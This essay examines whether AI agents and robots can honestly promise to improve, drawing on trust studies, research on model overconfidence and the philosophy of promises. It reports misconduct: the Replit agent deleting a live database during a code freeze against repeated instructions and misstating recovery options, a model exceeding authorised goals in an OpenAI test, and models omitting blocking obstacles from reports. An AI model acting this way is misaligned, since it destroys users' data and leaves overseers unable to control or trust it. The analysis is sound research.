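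Relying on the improving software was sensible because its past average mattered less than how well it was likely to do next. Its error had averaged about 4.8 per cent over the last four rounds and was still falling slightly. Participants may therefore have been responding only to its recent accuracy, without any particular belief about learning.

Comparing the software with the human adviser helps separate the two explanations. The human gave exactly the same estimates as the software, but improvement did not increase the human's influence. If recent accuracy were the whole explanation, it should have. Berger and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that people already expect humans to learn, so seeing improvement would change only their view of the software.

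In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven studies and found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm presented as able to learn from its mistakes. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people and found that their preference for humans over AI shrank significantly when both were improving. The effect appeared in tattoo design, law, logistics and sales.

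A single word can produce some of this effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,167 people chose whether to use algorithms for financial or healthcare tasks. People used algorithms labelled "learning" more than unlabelled ones. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements also increased use of the labelled algorithms more than use of the unlabelled ones. The label seems to have helped people see good performance as a trend that would continue.

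Like an update notice, the label gives people a reason to expect improvement, but it describes how the system works in general and doesn't respond to a particular failure. The software in Berger and colleagues' experiment made no claims about itself. These studies show that people rely more on machines they believe can learn, but not that adding a promise would increase that reliance further. Users can also easily be wrong about whether a given system learns between attempts.

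Describing a system as one that learns can also make people less forgiving when something goes badly wrong. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) studied how consumers react when a company's algorithm causes harm. People forgave the company less if the algorithm used machine learning or if the company had given it human characteristics. This may be because they hold a system that seems to think for itself more responsible for its actions, much as the warehouse researchers suggested about robots with apparent intentions.

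This is compatible with the experiments on advice, because the consumers were judging a company after serious harm, while the call-centre managers were deciding whether to use a forecast that was a few per cent off. A company that advertises its system's ability to learn could gain more users while the system performs well, then face more anger when the system fails.

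## Can a robot or AI system know or control whether it will do better?

A machine's next attempt can go better than its last because of luck, or because something in the machine or around it has changed. People make most of the lasting changes, such as cleaning a lens or releasing a new model. The changes a system can make itself, such as checking its work before handing it over, are usually smaller and don't last as long. Language models also tend to overestimate how often they will succeed, so they can't reliably predict whether they will keep a promise to do better.

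### What can change before the next attempt

| What changes | Who usually changes it | How long the change lasts | Can the system do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | The user and the system | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of it | Yes |
| A saved memory or instruction file | The user, the developer or the system | Until someone edits or deletes it | Only if the product lets it write to the file |
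| A sensor's calibration | A technician or an automatic routine | Until the sensor drifts, gets dirty or takes a knock | Sometimes |
| The model's parameters, through retraining | The developer | Until the next retraining | Usually not |
| The whole model, through a new version | The developer | Until the developer replaces it | No |
| Permissions and safeguards around the system | The developer or the user | Until someone removes them | Not if they are to be of any use |

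A language model bases each reply on its context, which is the text it can process at one time. If a user points out that a file is in a different folder, that correction becomes part of the context and can improve the next answer. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the product has saved it. The correction can also disappear within one conversation, because the context has a maximum length and products may shorten or drop older text to make room.

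Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language descriptions, has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state. According to a description quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". A user who rolls back to a point before an error may therefore delete both the correction they gave the AI agent and any promise it made in reply.

A correction lasts longer if it is saved as text. Many coding agents read an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, when they start work on a project, and some can load "skills", which are stored prompts for particular kinds of task. A user who adds "never edit the payments folder" to such a file doesn't have to repeat it each session. If the product lets the agent edit the file, the agent can record the lesson itself, which is about as close as a language model comes to acting on a resolution.

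But an instruction file only adds text to the context, and the model may still fail to follow it. The instructions also become outdated. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, the software developer Eric Provencher advises people to revisit them with each new model, because users have accumulated a lot of bloated guidance to correct weaknesses that newer models don't have.

Robots also have physical parts that can change. In the hospital delivery experiment, the robot's story was that a staff member had cleaned its smudged camera. Some robots can recalibrate a sensor without help, for example by looking at a marker whose position they know. But no robot can recalibrate to correct a fault it can't detect, and few can clean their own camera lenses.

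Retraining changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Commercial language models usually keep the same parameters throughout a conversation, so complaining to one does not retrain it. The developer may later train on some conversations, but any benefit would come in a future model, and one complaint among millions of conversations may have no noticeable effect.

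A new version can make a much bigger difference. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a test of whether its models go beyond what a user has authorised when a task is hard or impossible. It based the test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. With the safeguards used in OpenAI's products switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised goals in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have produced that improvement by promising to do better.

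New versions can also get worse in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next models, released two months after GPT-6 Astra, performed about as well on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who complains about a failure may therefore be told truthfully that the model has been updated, even though the new version is worse in that respect.

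### Trying again and checking the result

Sometimes the next attempt succeeds even though nothing has changed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 40 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of solving it on the second try, whether or not it has promised to do better.

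A system that can tell a good result from a bad one can take advantage of this. Suppose a coding agent has a reliable test for whether its program works, and each attempt has an independent 40 per cent chance of passing. If it makes up to three attempts and submits only one that passes, its chance of success is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

The agent has nearly doubled its success rate without getting better at programming. It can control whether it takes more care in this way, as long as the product gives it the time and tools.

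The method depends on the test, because without it the agent cannot tell which of its three attempts to choose. Repeated attempts also help much less when the failures have the same cause. An agent that has misunderstood the request, for example, will probably misunderstand it all three times. Scanning each serial number twice could help the warehouse robot from the trust experiments if its errors came from a shaky camera, but not if its database listed the wrong number.

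### Why a language model can write "I'll be more careful"

A language model generates text piece by piece, each time adding something likely to follow the text so far. Its training data includes many exchanges in which someone complains and someone else apologises and promises to take more care. Developers then train the model further to give replies that people rate as helpful and polite. After a user writes "You got this wrong again", a promise to do better is therefore a natural continuation.

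A model can write "I'll be more careful" without having found the cause of its error, and writing the sentence doesn't change its parameters, save a note or schedule a check. People can also make careless promises, but they normally remember them the next day, whereas a model without saved memory starts the next conversation with no information about the promise.

A model's promise to do better may affect what it does later in the same conversation, because the promise becomes part of its context. A model that has written "I'll run the tests before I submit" may be more likely to run them, since running them is a natural continuation of that text. "I'll be more careful" probably has less influence because it doesn't name a specific action. A user who wants a change in behaviour would do better to ask the model which step it will add, and then check for that step.

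### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking", and reports that when prompted to rate how badly it had behaved, it gave the catastrophe 95 out of 100. In California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent also acknowledges the rule but does not commit to following it, writing, "I understand you're not okay with me making database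 changes without permission."

If the agent had added "it won't happen again", there would have been little reason to believe it. Lemkin had already put the rule into the conversation many times. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent kept making unauthorised code changes despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. A promise from the agent would have added only one more sentence to the conversation, so it was unlikely to stop the changes.

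"Panicked" is also a poor diagnosis, because an engineer couldn't do much with it. It describes the deletion in terms of a human emotion, and the model may have produced it simply because a person might explain such a mistake that way. SaaStr identified a fixable cause, the agent's direct access to the live data while it was developing the software. SaaStr had never imagined that the preview and development versions used the same database as its customers.

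Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days by announcing changes to the product. The table compares how each change deals with a similar error.

| Replit's change | Effect on a similar error | Does it depend on the agent following instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live data | A destructive command during development no longer reaches customers' data by default | No |
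| A planning mode | The user can discuss ideas with the agent while it cannot change the code | No |
| Better rollback | The user can recover more easily after an error | No |

The separate databases, planning mode and rollback would all help even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The first two limit what it can damage, while rollback lessens the effects of damage it has already done. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, and a company can keep promises like those by deciding to.

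Replit followed through on the main technical change. It launched the separate databases in a test version, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the launch as a response to the incident. Replit later introduced the planning feature as Plan Mode. Its current documentation still describes separate development and live databases, which have run on different infrastructure since December 2025. The agent could hardly have separated the databases itself, because it was working inside one customer's project and the shared database was part of the platform.

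The separation keeps this disaster from happening the same way again, but it does not rule out every loss of data. Replit's documentation warns that publishing an update that changes a live database's structure may need careful planning to avoid downtime or lost data.

The agent was also wrong about recovering the data. According to Fortune, it told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data by hand. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, its blunt confession was no guide to how much it knew. Lemkin could test its claim about the rollback by trying one.

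### An instruction that worked better than its absence

Adding instructions can sometimes improve a model's behavior without new software around it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

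The instructions changed the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. OpenAI added them before any user had to complain, and the models did not have to promise anything. The fix lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps the text in its product, and a company that uses the same model in its own product may need to write similar instructions. OpenAI reports a reduction in omissions, so some presumably remain.

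Several differences may explain why instructions worked here when Lemkin's eleven warnings did not. The models were different, and more than a year apart. The tasks also differed, since "Mention anything that blocked you" requires an extra sentence in a report, while a code freeze requires an agent built to change code to stop doing so. Most importantly, OpenAI measured the effect of its instructions over many test cases. Lemkin could see only that the warnings had failed in one long session, and they may well have prevented some changes.

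Unreported obstacles make it harder to tell whether a machine has kept a promise. In the warehouse experiments, participants could compare the serial numbers for themselves. But someone who asks a coding agent to analyse a year of sales may have only the agent's report to judge by. If the December file was missing and the report doesn't mention it, the user may believe the agent kept its promise to include every month.

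### How well models predict their own success

Even a system that can't control its performance might be able to predict it. If it predicted that it would fail, it could decline the task or pass it to a more capable system instead of promising to succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether Llama, GPT and Claude models could predict their own success. They gave each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked for the probability that it would succeed at each one. In a separate run, the model attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable models generally predicted no better, although the Claude models became steadily less overconfident from the weakest to the strongest.

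Most models could still distinguish easier tasks from harder ones to some degree, as measured by how well their estimates separated the tasks they solved from the tasks they failed. On this scale, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every task the model solved got a higher estimate than every task it failed. A model can score well and still be badly overconfident. If it gives 95 per cent to every task it solves and 85 per cent to every task it fails, it scores 1, even though its estimates for the failed tasks are far too high.

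The pattern also appears in more recent models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. They made these estimates from the task description alone, before taking any action. The table shows how far each model's average prediction exceeded its actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier set of tasks | Harder set of tasks |
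|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

If a model predicted that it would complete 60 tasks out of 100, it would complete 47 with a 13-point gap and 22 with a 38-point gap. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their performance fell. The two small models, whose names end in 9B, were more overconfident than the others, so they would have been the slowest to request help even though they needed it most.

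An overconfident model can still make a true promise to improve. Suppose an update raises a model's success rate, and the model overestimates that rate by 20 points both before and after the update. It would still be right that it had improved. "I'll do better" could then be true, though "I'll get it right" would be a much riskier promise. Neither study measured this, because the researchers did not change a model and then ask it to estimate the difference.

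### Learning from failure within a conversation

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the situation after an error, because all of a model's earlier attempts and results stayed in its context. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model estimated its chance of success. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

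The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and make 50 cents per offer.

All the models were still overconfident after eight contracts, predicting success more than half the time, but they responded to experience very differently. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only a little but became much choosier. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money with experience.

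The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer tasks, and had not become much better at recognising which ones they could do. Suppose a model can solve five of ten tasks. If it accepts all ten, it wins $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the five it rates itself most likely to solve, and can solve three of them, it wins $3 and loses $2. It could rank the tasks just as well before, but now it uses the ranking to decide which to accept.

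Here the model does learn from failure on its own, but it learns to avoid tasks, which doesn't help a user who needs the task done. The learning also depends on the earlier results staying in the context. The model's parameters don't change, so in a new conversation it would presumably start with its original optimism.

#### Whether models act on what they say

The contracts also provide some evidence about whether a model's actions match its words. A decision-maker who cares only about average profit should accept a contract whenever the chance of success, *p*, makes the expected profit positive:

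*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = 2*p* − 1.

Suppose a model is offered a task that earns it a dollar if it succeeds and loses it a dollar if it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 70 per cent, it expects to make 40 cents on average, so it should accept. If its real chance is 50 per cent, it will only break even on average. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated and their attitudes to risk. Their decisions went wrong mostly because their estimates were too high.

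Sonnet 3.5 is a partial exception, because its behaviour changed far more than its stated predictions did. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion. The model's stated predictions may also have lagged behind whatever was driving its decisions. Either way, someone who only asked the model how confident it was would have missed most of what it had learned.

Acting in line with a probability is also much easier than keeping a promise. The model decided immediately after giving its estimate, whereas an agent that promises on Monday to ask before deleting files has to apply the promise on Thursday, in the middle of a long task and perhaps in a different conversation. Each contract also involved a new task, so the results can't show how often a model repeats a particular mistake after a user corrects it. The Replit agent kept making changes it had been told not to make, but one reported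 case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could correct a model's error, ask some copies of the model to promise not to repeat it, save an instruction for other copies, and then give all of them a task that invites the same mistake. Running the test in the same conversation and in a new one would separate the effects of the promise, the correction and the saved instruction.

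#### Confidence that grows during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model judges its chance of success better once it has started a task. They gave ten models 500 software problems, with up to 70 uses of tools such as running a command or reading a file. After each use, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem.

Most models' estimates did not improve, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first step. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at this than other models.

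A coding agent may be in a worse position to promise success midway through a repair than at the start. By then it has produced a lot of plausible work, and each completed step can look like progress even if the whole approach is wrong.

The newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warned that self-prediction could improve quickly. In the first two experiments, they turned off the models' extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before estimating whether it would succeed. A current model that can reason first may predict better. The overconfidence in *Blind Spots* suggests the problem persisted as of October 2026, at least among the models it covers.

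### Why "it won't happen again" is such a strong claim

Suppose that a machine really has improved and that it makes errors independently, each task having the same chance of going wrong. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an error is

(1 − error rate)ⁿ.

A system with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). At an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰).

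| Error rate | Chance of 10 clean tasks | Chance of 100 clean tasks | Chance of 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a developer reduces an agent's error rate from 5 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent. "I'll do better" is then true, but if the agent says "it won't happen again", it has a 63 per cent chance of breaking that promise within 100 tasks. If it makes the same promise to 1,000 users who each give it 100 tasks, it will break it for about 630 of them.

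If its error rate stayed at 5 per cent, the agent would still have a 60 per cent chance of keeping the same promise for ten tasks, so someone who judged it at that point might give it credit for an empty promise. The improved agent could still make a mistake within 100 tasks, and someone who judged it then might condemn it for a promise that had a sound basis.

Counting the errors is fairer than asking whether there were any. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate is about twelve times as likely to make exactly one error in 100 tasks as an agent with a 5 per cent rate. A user who catches that one error therefore has good evidence that the agent improved, even though it broke its promise.

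The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A robot's mistakes will tend to cluster if a dirty lens causes them. Suppose tasks come in blocks of ten, and every task fails in 1 per cent of blocks while none fail in the rest. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of 100 clean tasks is now 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. A promise is more likely to be kept when errors cluster, but an unlucky user gets ten errors at once.

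The promise "it won't happen again" is also more likely to be kept if "it" refers to one kind of error. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 1 per cent of tasks, and a tenth of those mistakes involve editing the wrong file. It then edits the wrong file in 0.1 per cent of tasks and has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without doing so. But a user who hears this promise after losing an afternoon's work may not care whether the next loss has the same cause.

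Replit's separate databases normally keep live data out of reach of any destructive command the agent issues during development, however many tasks it carries out. They don't make the agent less likely to issue such a command. A developer who has blocked an error has a much better basis for saying "it won't happen again" than one who has made the error five times rarer, provided that the block holds and there is no other way round it.

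## Can a speaker promise honestly without being able to guarantee the result?

An honest promise doesn't require a guarantee, which nobody can give. A friend who promises to meet a train, for example, could fall ill on the way to the station. But good intentions aren't always enough to make a promise honest. A promise invites someone else to depend on the speaker, so a speaker who knows that failure is fairly likely has to say so or promise less.

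To set aside whether a machine can have intentions or owe anyone anything, suppose a human warehouse worker hands over the wrong box and says, "I'll get the right box next time."

### What makes a promise sincere

In the best-known analysis, *What is a Speech Act?*, the philosopher John Searle (1965) set out nine conditions for making a sincere promise. Some apply to almost any serious conversation, such as both people speaking the language and nobody acting in a play. The table applies the five that most distinguish promises from other statements.

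| What Searle requires | Does the worker's promise meet it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker describes a future act of their own | Mostly. Picking a box is the worker's act, but whether it is the right box may also depend on the label |
| The hearer wants the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this | Yes |
| It isn't obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway | Yes, because the worker has just picked a wrong box |
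| The speaker intends to do it | Yes, if the worker means to pick the right box |
| The speaker intends the words to create an obligation | Yes, if the worker accepts that the partner may complain about another wrong box |

The third condition explains why promises so often follow failures. In Searle's example, a happily married man promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week, which would worry her more than comfort her. A worker who had never picked a wrong box would similarly puzzle people by promising to get the next one right.

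None of Searle's conditions concerns how likely the speaker is to succeed. He thinks intending to do something already implies believing it possible, so he doesn't list that belief separately. The belief is a very weak requirement, because a worker who gets only one box in twenty right can still believe it possible to get the next one right, and can sincerely intend to.

Searle also counts an insincere promise as a promise. The speaker doesn't intend to keep it but takes responsibility for intending to, which is why "I promise to do it, but I don't intend to" sounds absurd. If the worker plans to grab whichever box is nearest, the promise still counts, but it gives the partner a false impression of the worker's intentions.

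Mendoza objects in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that a sincere intention doesn't ensure the speaker can do what they promised. The objection matters most when the promise is about skill. For example, if someone can't read the labels on a set of boxes, their sincere promise to pick the right one does little to help a partner who needs it.

Searle requires more for an assertion than for a promise, because a speaker must have some basis for thinking an assertion true. On his account, a speaker needs a basis to say "the next box will be right" but only an intention to say "I promise that I'll get the next box right." That seems backwards, since the promise sounds like the stronger statement.

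### Excuses and known risks

A speaker can promise honestly without ruling out every way of failing, because some failures are excusable. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, imagine a friend who promises to collect someone from a railway station at five. If an earthquake destroys the road, nobody expects the friend to turn up, even if the promise didn't mention earthquakes. But if the friend's car often won't start and it fails again that day, the passenger can fairly complain that the friend shouldn't have promised.

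Suppose a friend promises to collect someone in a car the friend knows is unreliable. An earthquake could also prevent the trip, so if honesty required a guarantee, nobody could honestly promise to collect anyone. The risk from the car bears on the friend's honesty in a way the earthquake doesn't, because the friend knew about it and the passenger didn't. A worker who often misreads serial numbers is in the same position as the friend.

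*Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (Liberman, 2019) similarly allows for what speakers don't know about themselves. A teacher who marked ten essays yesterday can reasonably promise to mark ten today, even if bad news later makes it impossible to concentrate. But a promise to mark a hundred in a day would be unrealistic from the start.

### How confident the speaker has to be

Philosophers who think an honest promise requires more than an intention to keep it disagree about how much more. Liberman proposes four requirements: the promised act must be morally permissible, the promise must not deceive anyone, the speaker must be firmly committed to keeping it, and the speaker must blamelessly believe they will be able to. The last requirement rules out a promise from the worker who gets one box in twenty right, however keen they are.

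In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor argues for a stricter rule, that people should promise only what they know they will do. The evidence is that it sounds odd to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will." Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese found the equivalent sentences just as odd. People also cite a lack of knowledge when they decline to promise. When a North Vietnamese negotiator pressed Henry Kissinger in 1973 to promise faster removal of landmines, Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know."

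An intention is easier to combine with doubt than a promise is. "I intend to finish by Friday, but I don't know whether I'll manage it" sounds normal. If promising only expressed an intention, replacing "intend" with "promise" wouldn't make the sentence strange, but it does.

Even Beddor's rule doesn't require a guarantee, because people ordinarily say they know things they could conceivably be wrong about, such as when a shop closes. Beddor also considers a softer version, on which the speaker only needs a reasonable belief that they know. A traveller could then promise to arrive by five if they had no reason to expect a delay, but not if their airline was often late.

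A worker who is aware of getting seven boxes in ten right doesn't know that the next one will be right, so on Beddor's account, that worker shouldn't make an unqualified promise to get it right.

### Deciding against the odds

Berislav Marušić gives the most developed argument that people can sometimes promise honestly despite evidence that they might fail. In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), he accepts that a sincere promise requires believing that one will keep it. "I promise to stay" means the same as "I will stay, I promise", and nobody can sincerely say "I will stay" without believing it.

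Promises that people often break pose a problem. Suppose a couple about to marry know that many marriages end in divorce and have no evidence that theirs is different. If they believe they'll stay together, they seem to be ignoring the evidence, and if they don't believe it, their vows are insincere.

Marušić thinks that a promise requires at least as much confidence as an assertion. Someone who thinks a friend's train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time can't sincerely assert that the friend will be on time. On this view, a speaker who is only 66 per cent confident of doing something can't sincerely promise to do it either.

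Marušić's solution depends on the difference between predicting and deciding. A bystander can only predict whether the couple will stay together, and so should go by the evidence, but the couple can decide. When an action is up to the person promising it, he argues, they should settle whether they will do it by considering their reasons for doing it. If those reasons are good enough, they can rationally believe they will do it, even though the statistics suggest a serious risk of failure.

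Marušić thinks people should take statistics into account, but in different ways depending on whether the outcome is up to them. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*, he gives the example of a runner who has an 80 per cent chance of getting a marathon place through a lottery and, with a place, an 80 per cent chance of running. The overall chance is 64 per cent. The runner doesn't control the lottery and can only plan to run if they get a place. The risk of giving up, however, is a reason to train hard and to ask whether the race is worth the effort. Marušić, following Jean-Paul Sartre, considers it close to bad faith to treat that risk as a forecast, because the runner would be denying their own freedom to carry on.

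#### Objections to Marušić

Critics have mostly accepted that people can resolve to do something difficult against the odds, but they object to promising it, because a promise affects someone else's plans. D'Cruz and Kalef discuss an example from Marušić's *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), in which someone considers promising to wait for a lover who is going to war. They say that if about two-thirds of people break such promises, the person needs some reason to expect to do better, such as an unusual relationship or a plan for dealing with the usual temptations. In their view, it is irresponsible to promise without a good enough reason, and having one means the promise no longer goes against the evidence.

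Brinkerhoff (2021) similarly concludes in *The Promising Puzzle* that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that people's evidence often supports believing they will succeed, even where many others have failed.

*From Outside of Ethics* (2018), a review of Marušić's book, questions whether anyone can take difficulty seriously without making a prediction. A gambler who wants to quit can pay casinos to ban them. Marušić can say that the ban makes quitting easier, which is a reason to arrange it. But a gambler who values willpower might prefer the harder route, and according to the review, only the high chance of failure shows why this is a mistake.

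Beddor replies that a good reason to make a promise doesn't give the speaker the knowledge that the promise requires. If someone offered a million dollars to anyone who asserted that it will rain tomorrow, people would have an excellent reason to say so but still wouldn't know whether it will rain. Similarly, promising a spouse to give up smoking may make quitting more likely, which is a reason to promise, but the promise can still be defective.

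The objections are convincing when the listener will plan around the promise. The lover at war may turn down other chances of happiness, and if the other person stops waiting, the loss is just as great however strong their reasons for waiting were. Marušić's argument works better for resolutions, because the person who makes a resolution is usually the one who suffers if it fails.

### Results that don't depend on effort

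Even if Marušić is right about marriage, his argument doesn't cover the worker's promise. He says something is up to a person if they could fail only by ceasing to try. Someone who has quit smoking fails only by lighting a cigarette. But a law school applicant may study as hard as possible and still lose the place to better candidates, so getting in isn't up to them. Marušić also takes an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone can't sincerely promise to make ten carbon copies in one attempt because, however hard they press, they don't know whether the tenth sheet will take the ink.

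A worker who is trying to pick the right box can look carefully at a serial number and still misread it. Success is therefore not entirely up to the worker, and deciding to get it right can't replace evidence about how often they do.

Marušić lets people set some possibilities aside when they promise. A bride can promise a lifelong marriage although her husband might leave her, because both understand that the promise isn't about that. The worker can't set misreadings aside in the same way, because the partner has just received a wrong box and wants to know whether it will happen again. "I'll get the right box unless I misread the label" would exclude the mistake the partner is worried about.

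Part of the task may still be up to the worker. Suppose that out of 100 boxes, the worker picks 70 correctly, gets 20 wrong without checking the label, and gets 10 wrong after checking carefully. If checking would have prevented all 20 careless mistakes, a worker who always checks will be right about 90 per cent of the time. On Marušić's account, the worker can decide to check every label and can promise to do so, despite having often failed to, but can only predict the roughly 10 per cent of mistakes that checking doesn't prevent.

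Liberman would judge the two kinds of error almost the other way round. She thinks speakers can promise in good faith when the uncertainty comes from outside. For example, a farmer can promise his daughter a farm that the government might seize, provided the daughter knows about the risk. Liberman considers doubts about one's own willpower worse, because a speaker who expects to give in to temptation isn't fully committed. She would therefore be harder than Marušić on a worker who promises to check every label while expecting to get lazy.

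Misreading a label doesn't quite fit either of Liberman's categories, because the cause is internal to the worker but unrelated to willpower. Her requirement that people have a realistic view of their abilities covers it better. If the worker knows that three in ten attempts fail even when made carefully, the promise is unrealistic even if the worker is fully committed to it.

### Trustworthy people and the promises they avoid

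A speaker can be honest and still promise too much. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley treats trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which requires competence as well as sincerity. Trustworthiness in this sense depends on how a person behaves, whereas the trustworthiness ratings in the robot experiments record an impression. In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, Hawley says that a trustworthy person must be cautious in accepting commitments and diligent in fulfilling them, whatever their motives.

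If a worker makes 100 separate promises to get the next box right, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, about 30 will go unfulfilled, even if the worker meant every one. On Hawley's account that worker is untrustworthy. If the errors come from poor eyesight, trying harder won't make the worker more trustworthy, but promising less would.

This makes it possible to be trustworthy by promising almost nothing, and Hawley accepts that uncertainty pushes trustworthy people towards caution and away from generosity. But people can't always refuse to promise, because friends and employees have usually committed themselves to take on some further commitments. A warehouse worker who won't promise anything about any box isn't doing the job, so it helps to have an option between a full promise and no promise.

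### Promising to try

A speaker who can't guarantee a result can compromise by promising to try. D'Cruz and Kalef give the example of an Olympic luger whose young daughter asks her to promise a gold medal. The luger can't control how well her rivals do, so she promises to try. She is fully committed to winning, but the weaker promise keeps her daughter from relying on a medal nobody can guarantee.

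Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that promising to try to do something is always wrong when doing it is entirely up to the speaker. Someone who says "I promise to try to be faithful" misleadingly implies that circumstances might prevent them from being faithful, when the only obstacle would be their own choice.

D'Cruz and Kalef think that a speaker can honestly promise only to try. A piano student whose teacher demands three hours of practice a day might promise to try, because she has other work and limited willpower. She could keep to the schedule if she gave up everything else, but she is being honest about how far she is prepared to go. They agree with Marušić that a promise to try can also mislead. When a car dealer takes a deposit and promises to "try" to hold the car until Monday, he implies that something might stop him, although all he has to do is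 not sell it.

The disagreement matters less for the warehouse worker, because Marušić accepts promises to try when something outside a person's control might prevent success, such as a late train that might make someone miss a meeting. Even then, he warns, people can use such promises to keep their options open. They are also hard to check, because if the next box is wrong, the partner can't easily tell whether the worker was careful. The worker can avoid much of this vagueness by naming the steps, such as reading the number aloud before lifting the box.

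### A 70 per cent chance, stated three ways

Now suppose the worker already checks every label carefully and still gets only 70 per cent of boxes right. The worker knows this, but the partner doesn't. Nothing about the job has changed since the last mistake. The table compares three things the worker could say.

| Statement | What the worker commits to | If the next box is wrong | How the statement could mislead |
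|---|---|---|---|
| "I promise I'll get the right box next time." | The right box | The worker has broken the promise | The partner may think that success is almost certain |
| "I promise I'll try to get the right box next time." | A real effort | The worker has kept the promise, if they tried | The partner may think that trying will improve the odds |
| "I'll probably get the right box next time. I'm right about seven times in ten." | Nothing | The forecast may still have been sound | The partner may not realise that the next box is unusually hard |

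The full promise is the most misleading, even if the worker sincerely intends to keep it. How much harm it does depends on what the partner would do differently. Suppose it takes one minute to check a box, and a wrong box that slips through wastes five. If the partner doesn't check, the average loss per box is

0.30 × 5 = 1.5 minutes,

so checking is worthwhile. If the promise persuades the partner that the worker is 95 per cent reliable, the expected loss without checking seems to be only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes. The partner stops checking and loses an extra half a minute per box on average. Here the partner should check unless the worker is right more than 80 per cent of the time, so the difference between 70 and 95 per cent matters a great deal. If a wrong box wasted only two minutes, the partner would do better not to check in either case, and the false impression would cost nothing.

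The worker therefore needs to disclose the 70 per cent, at least roughly, unless the partner already knows it. Liberman thinks that shared knowledge or an explicit warning can stop an uncertain promise from deceiving anyone. But adding the warning to the full promise produces the kind of odd sentence Beddor discusses: "I promise I'll get the right box, but there's a 30 per cent chance that I won't." The partner would reasonably ask what the worker was promising. Beddor advises the traveller with the unreliable airline to promise less, for instance by promising to take a flight that should arrive at five while saying that it may be late.

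Beddor offers a weaker rule for people who find this too strict. It lets speakers make a promise if they know they will keep it unless they have an excuse. This might let the traveller promise to arrive by five, since a delayed flight is a reasonable excuse. It doesn't help the worker much, because misreading the label is what the partner wanted the worker to avoid.

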